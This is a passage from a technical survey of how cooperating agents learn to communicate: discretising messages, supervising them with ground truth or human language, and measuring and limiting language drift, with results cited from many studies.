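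The comparison also puts Gumbel-softmax at a slight disadvantage. Its agents kept sampling their symbols at random after training, and Vanneste and colleagues attribute some of the agents' mistakes to this. The speaker can instead send its most probable symbol, which Havrylov and Titov found gave slightly but consistently better results.

For a binary channel, the straight-through version of DIAL's unit is a reasonable first choice, and plain straight-through estimation is worth trying if the channel is clean and training time is short. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax suits a vocabulary of symbols. Randomised encoding suits numerical messages and channels with unknown errors, as long as the agents can keep their random numbers synchronised.

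### How discretisation fails

The clearest sign of failure is a drop in reward when the agents switch to discrete messages. To catch it early, Vanneste and colleagues ran test episodes with discrete messages every 50 or 100 iterations. But comparing the test reward with the training reward can hide the drop, because agents also stop exploring during tests, which raises their reward. A cleaner check is to run the same trained team twice without exploration, once with its training messages and once with discrete ones.

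If the reward drops when messages are thresholded, the speaker has probably encoded information in the decimal places. For example, a speaker can distinguish three doors by sending 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but a threshold turns all three into 1. A histogram of the activations will show this problem, because a binary code produces two separate peaks, while a code that relies on decimals produces values bunched together. The histogram check works only for methods that send real numbers in training. The plain straight-through agents in the comparison kept their activations below 0.5 on average and still communicated almost perfectly, because their listeners had only ever received bits.

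Unused symbols are harder to interpret. If a speaker sends one symbol whatever it sees, as the straight-through agents did under bit errors, the code has collapsed. But Mordatch and Abbeel encouraged their agents to leave symbols unused. When they gave the agents a smaller vocabulary from the start, training got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol. They therefore allowed 20 symbols and added a reward for choosing symbols that were already popular, so that agents could try many symbols early on and then settle on the few they needed. Besides counting the symbols in use, the designer therefore has to check whether situations that call for different actions still produce different messages.

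## Training with known correct answers

If the correct answer is available, it can guide a team's learning without any link between the agents' networks. A simulator, for example, records which door hides the goal, even if only one agent can see that door. The trainer can use this record to correct the speaker's message, the listener's choice or an agent's internal picture of the situation, and each use affects the team's language differently.

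### Where the truth can enter

Here $o$ is what the speaker sees, $m$ is its message, $o'$ is what the listener itself sees, and $h$ is an agent's hidden state.

| Use of the truth | Loss | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Target message $m^*$ | $-\log \pi(m^* \mid o)$ | What the speaker sends |
| Correct answer $y^*$ | $-\log p(y^* \mid o', m)$ | How the listener interprets the message |
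| Auxiliary prediction of a fact $s$ | $\lVert s - D(h)\rVert^2$ | The hidden state and whatever the agent computes from it |
| Reward only | $-(r-b)\log \pi(m \mid o)$ | What the speaker sends, by trial and error |

The loss $-\log p$ is zero when the agent gives the right option a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The extra network $D$ predicts the fact $s$ from the hidden state. If the fact is a category, such as another agent's goal, the trainer uses $-\log p$ to train $D$ too. In the last row, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the reward the agent expected.

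If the agents share neither weights nor gradients, each loss updates only the agent whose output it scores, so a label on the listener's answer does not train the speaker.

Reward is the weakest of the four signals. When a listener picks the wrong door out of four, a label shows which door was right, but a reward of zero shows only that its choice was wrong. Hill and colleagues also tested a harder version of their task, in which agents could see only nearby cells. Messages trained with reward raised the success rate to just 31.9%, from 30.3% with every message set to 0.

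With several speakers, a common reward also gives credit to the wrong messages. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) notes that a message that contributed nothing gets as much reinforcement as the one that carried the answer. One remedy is to rerun the episode without a given message and credit its speaker with the difference in reward. If the team earns 1 with the message and 0 without it, the speaker gets 1, but if the team earns 1 either way, the speaker gets 0.

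### Labels for the listener

A common arrangement trains the listener on correct answers and the speaker on reward. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, analysed it for a game in which the listener has to reconstruct what the speaker saw. If $X$ is the object and $M$ the message, the loss that both agents try to reduce splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\Vert\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

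The first part is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known, and only the speaker can reduce it. The second is the gap between the listener's guesses, $\rho$, and the best guesses anyone could make from the speaker's messages, $\rho^*$. The label trains the listener to close this gap.

A listener trained this way can help with the problem that Eccles and colleagues described, in which messages depend on the state too weakly to be worth acting on. In the earlier example, state 1 occurs 60% of the time, and the speaker sends A 55% of the time in state 1 and B 55% of the time in state 2. A listener trained on labels learns to give state 2 a probability of 35% after A and 45% after B. If the speaker's reward depends on the probability the listener gives to the correct answer, as in the game of Rita and colleagues, the speaker gains by sending B more often in state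 2.

However, the label can't create the first faint pattern, and it doesn't always stop a code from collapsing. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a speaker sees worked examples of a rule, such as "rotate the grid, then recolour it", and sends eight symbols to a listener, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. The listener learns from the correct output, while the speaker learns only from reward.

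When training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. The pair solved 2.3% of new three-step rules, compared with 15.8% when training began with single steps. When the listener's gradient was passed to the speaker, the pair solved 18% to 19%, whether training began with mixed rules or single steps. With a second set of rules, the speaker's messages never became nearly identical, and Capone found no way to predict which sets would cause this.

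### The half-image game

Lo and Sengupta cite Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, as their example of supervised learning, which they say uses ground truth to adjust messages. In that game, two agents look at different halves of an image that contains one coloured shape. Both have the same ten captions, such as "there is a blue square", and only one caption is correct. A round goes as follows:

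1. Each agent picks a caption from its own half of the image.
2. One agent, chosen at random, sends a message of eight bits, and the other replies with eight bits of its own.
3. Each agent picks a caption again. The pair succeeds if both final picks are right.

In 82% to 84% of the images, only one agent can see the shape, so the other needs its help.

Each agent's network combines its half-image and the message it has received into a hidden state $h$. It compares $h$ with each caption to get a probability for that caption. It then forms its message from $h$ and from the captions, weighted by how well they match. Training adds up four losses:

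$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(y^* \mid h)$ trains the agent to pick the correct caption $y^*$. It applies both before and after the messages.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = (r - V(h))^2$ trains an estimate $V$ of the coming reward.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}} = -(r - V(h))\log p(m \mid h)$ is REINFORCE, with $V(h)$ as the expected reward.
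- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -H(m \mid h)$ favours varied messages, so that the agents keep exploring.

The agents are rewarded for improving on their first picks. Each agent's score is 1 if its final pick is right and 0 if not, minus 1 if its first pick was right, and both agents receive the sum of the two scores. The pair receives 1 if the messages correct one agent's mistake, 0 if both agents were right all along, and −1 if one agent abandons a right answer because of a message. Graesser and colleagues found that this worked better than rewarding the final picks alone. An agent could in principle raise this reward by choosing badly at first, but the caption label trains the first pick to be right.

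The correct caption trains the guesses, but the losses don't specify what any of the eight bits should mean. The caption affects the messages indirectly, by determining the reward and by shaping the hidden state from which the agent forms its message. An agent that has learned to recognise a blue square, for example, has something useful to report. Lo and Sengupta's description is therefore right only if it refers to these indirect effects. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) still uses the same combination of a label for the answer, REINFORCE for the messages and a bonus for variety.

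### Two agents and larger groups

Graesser and colleagues tested for a common language by having each agent play against a copy of itself. Two agents trained together succeeded at a high rate with each other, but success fell to chance (10%) when each played with itself. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues later saw the same failure in their grid task. Graesser and colleagues call play between the two trained partners "cross-play", a term that now usually means play with partners from other training runs.

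This is expected from the counting argument, since most perfect two-way solutions use two different codes. Labels don't make a shared code more likely, because the correct caption is the same whichever code the agents use.

In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, where every agent played with every other, agents did as well when paired with themselves as with their partners. An agent never trained with itself, so it could read its own messages only because others in the group used them in the same way. Agents needed about 150,000 to 200,000 games each to reach an average success rate of 75%, whatever the size of the group.

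Graesser and colleagues then brought separately trained groups into contact. When a fifth of the possible links between two groups of ten were open, even agents that had never played with an agent from the other group learned to communicate with that group. Their success rate reached 65.6% when games between the groups were twice as frequent as games within them, and 52.4% when they were half as frequent. A larger group's code displaced a smaller group's, while groups of similar size ended up with a simpler mixture of both codes. In a chain of five groups, neighbouring groups understood each other, but the groups at the two ends did not.

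### Spare messages and imitation

The counting argument doesn't fully explain why groups of three converged. It relies on there being as many messages as states, but eight bits allow 256 messages for the game's 56 combinations of shape and colour, so three agents could each have used their own set of messages and learned to read the others' sets.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker sends one of 100 symbols to pick out an object in a scene. If the listener points to the wrong object, it is then told which one was right and trains on that label. The speaker trains on reward alone, and the agents share no weights or gradients.

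In one version, five agents always spoke and five always listened. In the others, all ten spoke and listened, using the same internal representations for both. The table gives the success rate, followed by the chance that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene, both as percentages.

| Images | Fixed roles | Both roles | Both roles, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 97.4 / 5.8 | 99.5 / 76.5 | 99.1 / 93.2 |
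| Objects in photographs | 97.9 / 1.6 | 99.1 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 94.1 |
| Faces | 88.5 / 13.8 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 97.4 / 82.7 |
| Everyday scenes | 82.6 / 10.1 | 97.9 / 66.5 | 96.5 / 81.9 |

When the agents' roles were fixed, each speaker favoured its own symbols and the listeners learned them all as synonyms, so the team communicated well without a common language. Having agents alternate between speaking and listening contributed most to creating one.

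Imitation adds the loss $-\log \pi(m \mid \text{scene, object})$ to the listener's training, where $m$ is the symbol the speaker used and $\pi$ is the listener's own rule for speaking. The target message comes from another agent, so no designer has to choose the right word. A common language helped newcomers. In a population of 100, a new listener needed about 10,000 games to learn the code if the population had trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 if the weight on imitation was high.

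### Supervising messages with the true state

A designer can also specify the correct message for each observation. If every owner trains on the same public list of messages, their agents will use the same language even when trained separately, which isn't possible with shared weights or gradients between agents. However, the agents then only learn to use a language the designer wrote, instead of developing their own.

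A looser kind of supervision requires messages to contain the true state and lets training choose the encoding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a system called ExpoComm, built for teams of up to 100 agents. The agents have a fixed order, and each sends its message to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, or to one of these at each step. Agents combine what they receive with what they remember, so news from one agent can reach all 100 within seven steps. When the trainer has access to the global state $s$, it adds

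$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \big(s - f(m_i)\big)^2$$

to the usual reinforcement learning loss, where $m_i$ is agent $i$'s message and $f$ is a prediction network that the designer discards after training. The gradient passes through $f$ into the network that produced the message, so this loss changes the speaker directly.

Using one predictor for all the agents also favours a common language. Suppose the state is $+1$ for a red door and $-1$ for a blue one, and two agents use opposite codes. If each agent had its own predictor, both predictors could be perfect. With a single predictor that isn't told who sent the message, a message of $+1$ would mean red half the time and blue the other half. The predictor's best guess would be 0, with a squared error of 1, the same as with no message. The error falls to zero only if the agents agree on a code.

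Li and colleagues tested ExpoComm on simulated infrastructure maintenance, measuring rewards relative to those of expert-designed rules. With 50 agents and one message per agent per step, ExpoComm scored 43.8 on a task with correlated components, against 24.8 for a team without messages. With random links between agents instead of its own network, it scored 34.6. On an offshore wind farm task, the scores with and without messages were much closer, 64.7 and 62.5, and messages gave no gain with 100 agents. These scores are for the complete system, so they don't isolate the effect of supervision. But in a separate test, Li and colleagues found that messages could harm the agents' decisions when training included no auxiliary loss.

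In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) use the state to edit a protocol written as a computer program. A language model first writes the program from a description of the task. The trainer then fits a decoder to recorded episodes and checks which parts of the state each agent can recover, with and without its messages. The language model uses these results to revise the program, first adding information that agents are missing and then evening out differences between agents. Further rounds of revision brought negligible gains. The agents don't have to invent the protocol themselves, but they still have to learn how to use the messages.

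### Auxiliary predictions

Other methods train agents to represent the situation accurately, without supervising their messages. *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (2024) decodes each agent's hidden state into a map and compares it with the true map. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents predict one another's movements and rewards. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) trains teams of language models in a similar way, using finished episodes to label what each agent should have believed about the task and what its partner did.

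These losses train a listener to use messages before the messages affect its actions. A pattern in the messages may improve a prediction even if it is too weak to change the best action. The speaker can also learn from the listener's prediction error if that error can pass back through the channel. Otherwise, the speaker benefits only from learning to make its own predictions, which improves the hidden state that produces its messages.

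The trainer can also make the prediction from the message itself. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict a sender's action from its message, which encourages the sender to reveal its next action. *M2I2* (2025) reconstructs the global state from encoded messages and predicts the team's joint actions.

### When a correct message isn't enough

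Supervising the speaker doesn't guarantee that the listener will learn to use the messages. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *Latent Telepathy*, simulated a scout that can see which of two corridors is blocked and a navigator that can't. As a check, they had the scout send the true answer as a single bit. The navigator learned from reward alone, and in two runs it chose the clear corridor in 44% and 53% of episodes, compared with 51% without a message.

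The navigator was choosing its velocity ten times a second. To reach the other corridor, it had to steer the same way for about thirty steps, which random exploration almost never produced, so it never learned to use the bit. When Wang and colleagues let it choose a corridor once per episode instead, it picked the clear one 98.8% of the time with the true bit and 49.6% with an empty message. They recommend that other teams also test their listeners with correct messages. If a perfect message doesn't help, the problem is how the listener explores or acts, which better messages won't fix.

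### What labels cost

All of this requires someone who knows the correct answer during training. Wang and colleagues trained their navigator on reward because, they argue, nobody in a deployed team can label what a teammate should say. Labels also have to cover every situation that matters. The trainer can skip situations without labels, as *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* does for beliefs about the task, but the agents then get no correction there.

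The choice of labels also limits the code. Suppose a message can carry one bit, and the state records a hazard as $\pm1$ and the brightness of the room as $\pm3$. A message about the hazard leaves a squared error of 9, while a message about the brightness leaves an error of 1. A loss like ExpoComm's would therefore favour reporting the brightness, even if only the hazard affected the task. The reward would favour reporting the hazard, so the result would depend on how the designer weighted the loss and the reward.

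Agents that develop their own language may also categorize things differently from people. In Toquebiau and colleagues' experiment with faces, one symbol went with smiling, young and blond faces together. Capone's reward-trained codes grouped rules in ways that had little to do with how people describe them. A designer who fixes the categories in advance can't find out whether the agents' own categories would be better, though neither result shows that they are.

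A labeller that serves the whole team is also a centralised part of training. By Amato's standard, a team trained on the global state is centralised even if its agents share no weights or gradients. Labels don't have to come from a central source, though. In Toquebiau and colleagues' game, the speaker could in principle supply the label by pointing to the object it meant.

The usual defence is that labels take little extra work in a simulator, which has to compute the true state anyway, and that the agents don't need them after training. ExpoComm's predictor, for example, is used only during training. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) reduces the dependence further by using the true state only to label a small amount of data from random play. This data trains a model of what the agents can't see, and the agents then learn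 their task separately, without access to the state. The defence is strong for teams that finish learning in the simulator, but weaker for teams that keep learning in use, because they have no labels for situations the simulator never produced.

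## Training the messages on human language

A designer who wants to specify the agents' messages can use an existing human language instead of inventing a code. All the agents then share a language from the start, so they don't have to settle on one of many equally good codes, and people can read their messages. The agents may also be able to work with partners they have never met, if those partners know the language.

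In a signalling game with $N$ states, labelled examples for $k$ of them leave only $(N-k)!$ of the $N!$ perfect codes. With ten states and four examples, 720 codes remain out of about 3.6 million. The agents earn the same reward with any of the 720, but only one is English. The designer has to supply more examples or use a language with enough structure for the agents to work out the rest. For example, an agent that has learned separate words for colours and shapes from red squares and blue circles can describe a blue square.

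### Combining descriptions with reward

Training has four steps, though designers differ in how they order and repeat them:

1. The designer collects pairs of an observation $o$ and a description $m^*$. People can write the descriptions, or a program or a language model can generate them.
2. The speaker learns to produce each description word by word, by reducing $-\sum_t \log p(m^*_t \mid m^*_{<t}, o)$.
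3. The listener learns to use the descriptions, for example by picking out the image that a caption describes.
4. The agents do the task together with their own messages and learn from the reward.

If the designer keeps the language losses during the last step, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}.$$

If $\lambda = 0$, training does not constrain the agents to use human language, and if $\lambda$ is very large, they imitate the descriptions and learn little from the reward.

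*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) was an early test of such a mixture. The sender alternated between learning the conventional names of objects and playing a game in which it had to point out one of several images. The agents still reached perfect coordination, and many of their symbols now had meanings that people could look up.

### Whether imitation or reward should come first

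In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020), Lowe, Gupta and colleagues use the term supervised self-play for training that combines supervision with self-play. They compare ways of ordering the two in two games. In the first, a speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener has to reconstruct it. The target language has 60 words, one for each value. In the second, a speaker describes a photograph in English and a listener has to pick it out from ten. The messages have up to 15 words from a vocabulary of 100, and the listener's gradient reaches the speaker through straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The aim in both games is to train a listener that understands an expert speaker of the target language.

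The study names six schedules:

| Schedule | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | Play until they solve the task, then imitate |
| Imitation first | Imitate until they stop improving, then play |
| Random | Choose between the two at random for each update |
| Alternating | Imitate first, then switch between blocks of play and blocks of imitation |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | The same, but the speaker stops learning after the first imitation phase |
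| Alternating, speaker sometimes frozen | The same, but the speaker stops learning only at random times |

In both games, agents did better when they trained by imitation before self-play than when they trained in the opposite order. With a fixed number of examples, they did best when they used all of them before starting self-play. This went against a common plan in the field, which was to let a language emerge and then translate it into a human one.

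Part of the reason is that agents have trouble inventing any language, and the one they invent is usually far from the target. But Lowe and colleagues also tested an idealised case in which the invented languages had the same structure as the target and differed only in word meanings and word order. Agents that started from these languages still needed three times as many examples as agents that started with imitation.

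For example, suppose self-play has taught a team to say "blue" for a red door and "red" for a blue one. If an example then teaches the speaker to say "red" for a red door, it says "red" for both doors until it also gets an example for the blue one, and the code stops working. If the example comes first, the speaker already says "red" for the red door when self-play begins, and self-play rewards it for finding another word for the blue one.

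In the photograph game, however, one phase of imitation followed by one of self-play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to imitation. In the alternating schedule, each block of self-play usually made the listener worse at understanding English, and the next block of imitation more than made up the loss. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. The differences among the better schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the schedules would rank the same way in other tasks. The safest reading is that a designer should begin with imitation and return to it regularly.

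Alternating also beat imitation alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions. But the captions didn't fully determine the language. Fifty agents that trained on the same 10,000 captions from different starting weights often disagreed about an image, and they did slightly better with their own partners than with others. A new agent trained to copy all fifty was a better listener than one from any single run of the method, and a majority vote among the fifty did better still.

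### Language drift

Agents that start with a human language can lose it when they later learn from reward, a problem called language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game to measure it in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both agents first learn to translate by training on a collection of talks. They then train together on image captions, where the first agent's reward is the probability that the second gives to the correct German sentence, with no direct score for the English.

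After this training, the first agent translated a French caption about a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second turned this into a perfect German sentence about a child on a rock. The word "punk" appeared in the first agent's translations of 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child", though no training text had linked the two words. The agents had come to use "punk" to mean "child", which worked as well between them as the usual word but would mislead anyone else.

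In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. Messages can lose their grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, and an agent's actions can stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one trade and carries out another. A designer who checks only the grammar would miss the second and third kinds.

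### Holding the language in place

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first agent's reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{1} \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{English}) + \beta_{2} \log p_G(\text{image} \mid \text{English})$$

The first term is the original reward, from the second agent $B$. The second term comes from a language model and is higher for sentences that look like ordinary English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to images and is higher if the English sentence fits the picture. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these rows was trained on Wikipedia articles.

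| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None after the initial translation training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only, first agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Reward, language model and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Freezing the speaker prevents drift completely but loses some of the gain. The language model restored most of the English, but it also made the agent overuse common items such as quotation marks. It doesn't check whether a fluent sentence describes the right picture, which the image term does. When the language model was trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia, the full method scored 26.2 on English, nearly the original score. Both terms also improved the German, so on this task more readable messages accompanied better results.

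The image term requires a picture for every sentence and a model that can match the two. Keeping the imitation loss requires only the original examples, but the result depends on how heavily that loss is weighted. Lu and colleagues tested different weights in the same translation game, with gradients passing between the agents in place of trial-and-error rewards. Training for the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. A low weight on imitation ($\lambda = 0.1$) gave a similar gain in German, but the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German score was nearly three points lower with a weight of 5 than with a weight of 1.

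Their own method, seeded iterated learning, avoids the choice of weight and doesn't need the human examples once the agents have learned to translate. It repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current agents, called the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
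5. Train the student listener to understand the new student speaker.

The teachers drift a little in each round. The student copies them only briefly, so it tends to learn patterns common to many messages and miss isolated oddities. Lu and colleagues checked this by scoring both agents' sentences with a language model, and in most rounds the student's English was more natural than its teacher's. When students instead copied the teacher's full probabilities for every word, which convey much more detail per example, those that imitated for a long time picked up the drift too.

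Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. The method has to continue for as long as the agents learn from reward, because the English began to deteriorate as soon as Lu and colleagues stopped it. The sentences also became more natural but no better at identifying the right image, so the method mostly preserves form. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that speakers trained this way fit human text less well than speakers that keep training on human text, but that the latter can collapse late in training. The paper therefore combines the two methods.

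For large language models, *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists remedies that need less compute, such as training only a small set of added weights, freezing some layers, or penalising divergence from the original model. The penalty subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(m \mid o)/\pi_0(m \mid o)\big)$ from the reward, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives "punk" a probability of 0.0001 in a caption about a child, and the trained model raises it to 0.5. Each use of the word then lowers the reward by $\beta \log 5000 \approx 8.5\beta$. Training preserves the new meaning only if it adds more reward than the penalty removes, and it adds none if "child" would have worked equally well.

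### LangGround

The methods so far suit agents that already produce sentences. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) applies human language to agents that exchange lists of numbers. Its system, LangGround, gets its examples from a language model because reinforcement learning needs far more data than people could reasonably write.

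Li and colleagues first had agents built on a language model perform the task through a text interface, and recorded what each agent saw, did and said. They then trained a separate team of small networks by reinforcement learning. Each small agent sends a vector $c$ of 256 numbers. If the record contains the agent's current observation and action, the trainer looks up the sentence the language model used there and converts it into an embedding $c_h$, a vector that lies near those of sentences with similar meanings. The language loss, $1 - \cos(c, c_h)$, is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A person can read a message by looking up the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest to it.

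The baselines included IC3Net, which has a similar architecture but no language loss, and the autoencoder method of Lin and colleagues. In a game where predators search a grid for prey, LangGround did about as well as the best baselines. In a harder search-and-rescue task, it finished in fewer steps than any baseline, though each method was trained only three times. The language model's sentences describe sensible play, so they may also have taught the agents what to pay attention to.

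Agents could describe prey in four squares where it had never appeared in training, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.82 with the language model's vectors for the same situations. But high similarity doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In one of the four published examples, the prey was at (1,1) but the nearest sentence placed it at (1,0). On a larger grid, similarity fell from 0.78 when the record covered every state to 0.30 when it covered half and 0.19 when it covered a quarter.

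Li and colleagues tested the agents with an unfamiliar partner by putting two of them in a team with one language-model agent. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Team | Prey, one square of vision | Prey, no vision beyond own square | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three language-model agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
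| Two LangGround, one language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two autoencoder agents, one language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents, one language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The language model can't interpret the autoencoder agents' messages, so these agents' results show how well a team can do through sensible actions alone. LangGround beat them by about two steps in the prey games, but that difference could easily be chance, given 24 episodes per condition and standard deviations of about five steps. It lost to them in search and rescue. The comparison with silent partners is more favorable to LangGround. All the small agents shared some of their weights in training, so the results don't show whether the sentences alone would have led agents with no shared weights to a common language.

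### Agents that speak in words

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further and have agents send actual words. Their system, LAMARL, gives each agent its own network. A program that they call an oracle turns any observation into a short description of what matters for the task, such as the compass position of a prey animal. Training combines the usual policy and value losses with two language losses:

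- A captioning loss trains the agent to generate the oracle's description of its own observation.
- A contrastive loss trains one encoder for the team's observations and another for their descriptions. It pulls the two encodings together if they belong to the same moment and pushes them apart otherwise, so that the agent learns what incoming words refer to.

An automatic weighting keeps all the losses improving at a similar rate. Training also uses centralised critics, but the agents don't share weights.

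Toquebiau and colleagues compared LAMARL with silent agents and with three kinds of agent that send real-valued vectors. The first kind learned its messages through gradients alone, the second also had to reconstruct its observations, and the third used a loss modelled on LangGround's. Across five tasks, with seven runs each, LAMARL always performed best at the end of training, and it learned fastest in three. Its messages averaged 1.19 words, while the vectors contained two or four numbers. The LangGround-style agents usually came second, but they did no better than silent agents in a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour. They may have been at a disadvantage because they had to fit a sentence's meaning into four numbers, while LangGround itself used 256.

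The oracle also helps LAMARL by picking out the facts worth reporting, and an emergent code gets no such help. This selection seems to matter, since agents that sent their entire raw observations did worse than agents that sent the oracle's short descriptions, even though the raw observations contained more information.

Learning to describe what they saw helped both silent agents and agents that received perfect messages from the oracle. This training evidently improved the agents' internal picture of the situation, much as training on auxiliary predictions does. LAMARL's own messages worked about as well as the oracle's.

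To test agents with new partners, Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams of four from up to four separate training runs and ran 25,000 episodes with each mix. All the communicating methods got worse as the teams became more mixed, but LAMARL declined only moderately and had the highest success rate in every mix. The LangGround-style agents declined about as much as agents with no language training. This suggests that sending words from a fixed vocabulary keeps the languages of separate runs more alike than sending vectors that merely lie near the right sentence. Some of LAMARL's decline may come from differences in how teams coordinate their movements, which a common language doesn't remove.

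The researchers also typed messages to the agents. When told that prey was to the north, agents in an empty grid moved north more often. The effect of "west" was less clear, because these agents already tended to move west. A person can therefore influence the team in plain language, at least with the few phrases it has learned.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, describe performance, efficiency and readability as competing goals and seek a compromise between words and vectors. Their agents learn compressed discrete symbols, which training then aligns with descriptions from a language model.

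### Teams of language models

Agents built on large language models start out with a human language, and often with the same weights, so they already share the kind of language that other methods are designed to create. They may not keep it during training, however. Studies that train such teams by reward mostly report task scores, and direct measurements of whether the messages stay readable are hard to find. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring this. It searches the output of trained agents for meaningful patterns, such as the use of "our" to suggest partnership in diplomatic messages, but it doesn't test whether a reader would understand the messages correctly.

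The closest evidence on reward comes from work on single models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. They prove that this reward does not limit how far the reasoning can move from human language, since any text is acceptable if the right answer follows it. Training a model to imitate example texts does limit this movement, because the model has to keep giving those texts high probability.

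Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics, with five runs for each model and method. They then gave other models part of a written solution, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, solutions from reward-trained models were harder to follow than those from imitation-trained models, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its gain came from learning to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with discovering new behaviour.

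Separate runs also drifted in different directions. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models followed one another's reasoning less well than imitation-trained ones did, although every run began with the same weights and used the same problems. If messages drift in the same way, two owners who start from one public model and train separately could end up with teams that understand each other less well than at the start.

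Unlike private reasoning, messages have to be understood by a partner. This keeps them informative, but it doesn't keep them in English if the partner is learning too, as the "punk" example shows. *TeamTR* (2026) trains a team of language models and limits how far each update can change an agent's messages. The limit is relative to the agent's current behaviour, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

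Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose language terms improved the translations. The proof concerns a model that approaches perfect reward by putting nearly all its probability on one answer, and it doesn't show how much drift a useful level of performance requires. A language constraint can help an agent search for good messages early in training and still limit its reward when it is close to the optimum.

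Language models can stop using English even when their weights don't change. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had two models treat a fictional alien. One saw the symptoms and could act, and the other had the list of treatments, which changed every round. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time. Some teams could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up time.

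With 2,000 characters per round, the teams succeeded 92% of the time and kept to English. With 150, they needed a shorter code. The full English instruction for one treatment takes 161 characters, more than the whole budget, and one team of GPT 5.4 agents sent it as "@L12gA". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the messages' perplexity, which is higher for text less like the English a language model predicts. Perplexity averaged 1,700 in teams with a tight budget and time for discussion, compared with 320 in teams that had neither. Different runs of the same model produced different codes. Teams of weaker open models stayed close to English and failed every round on the tight budget.

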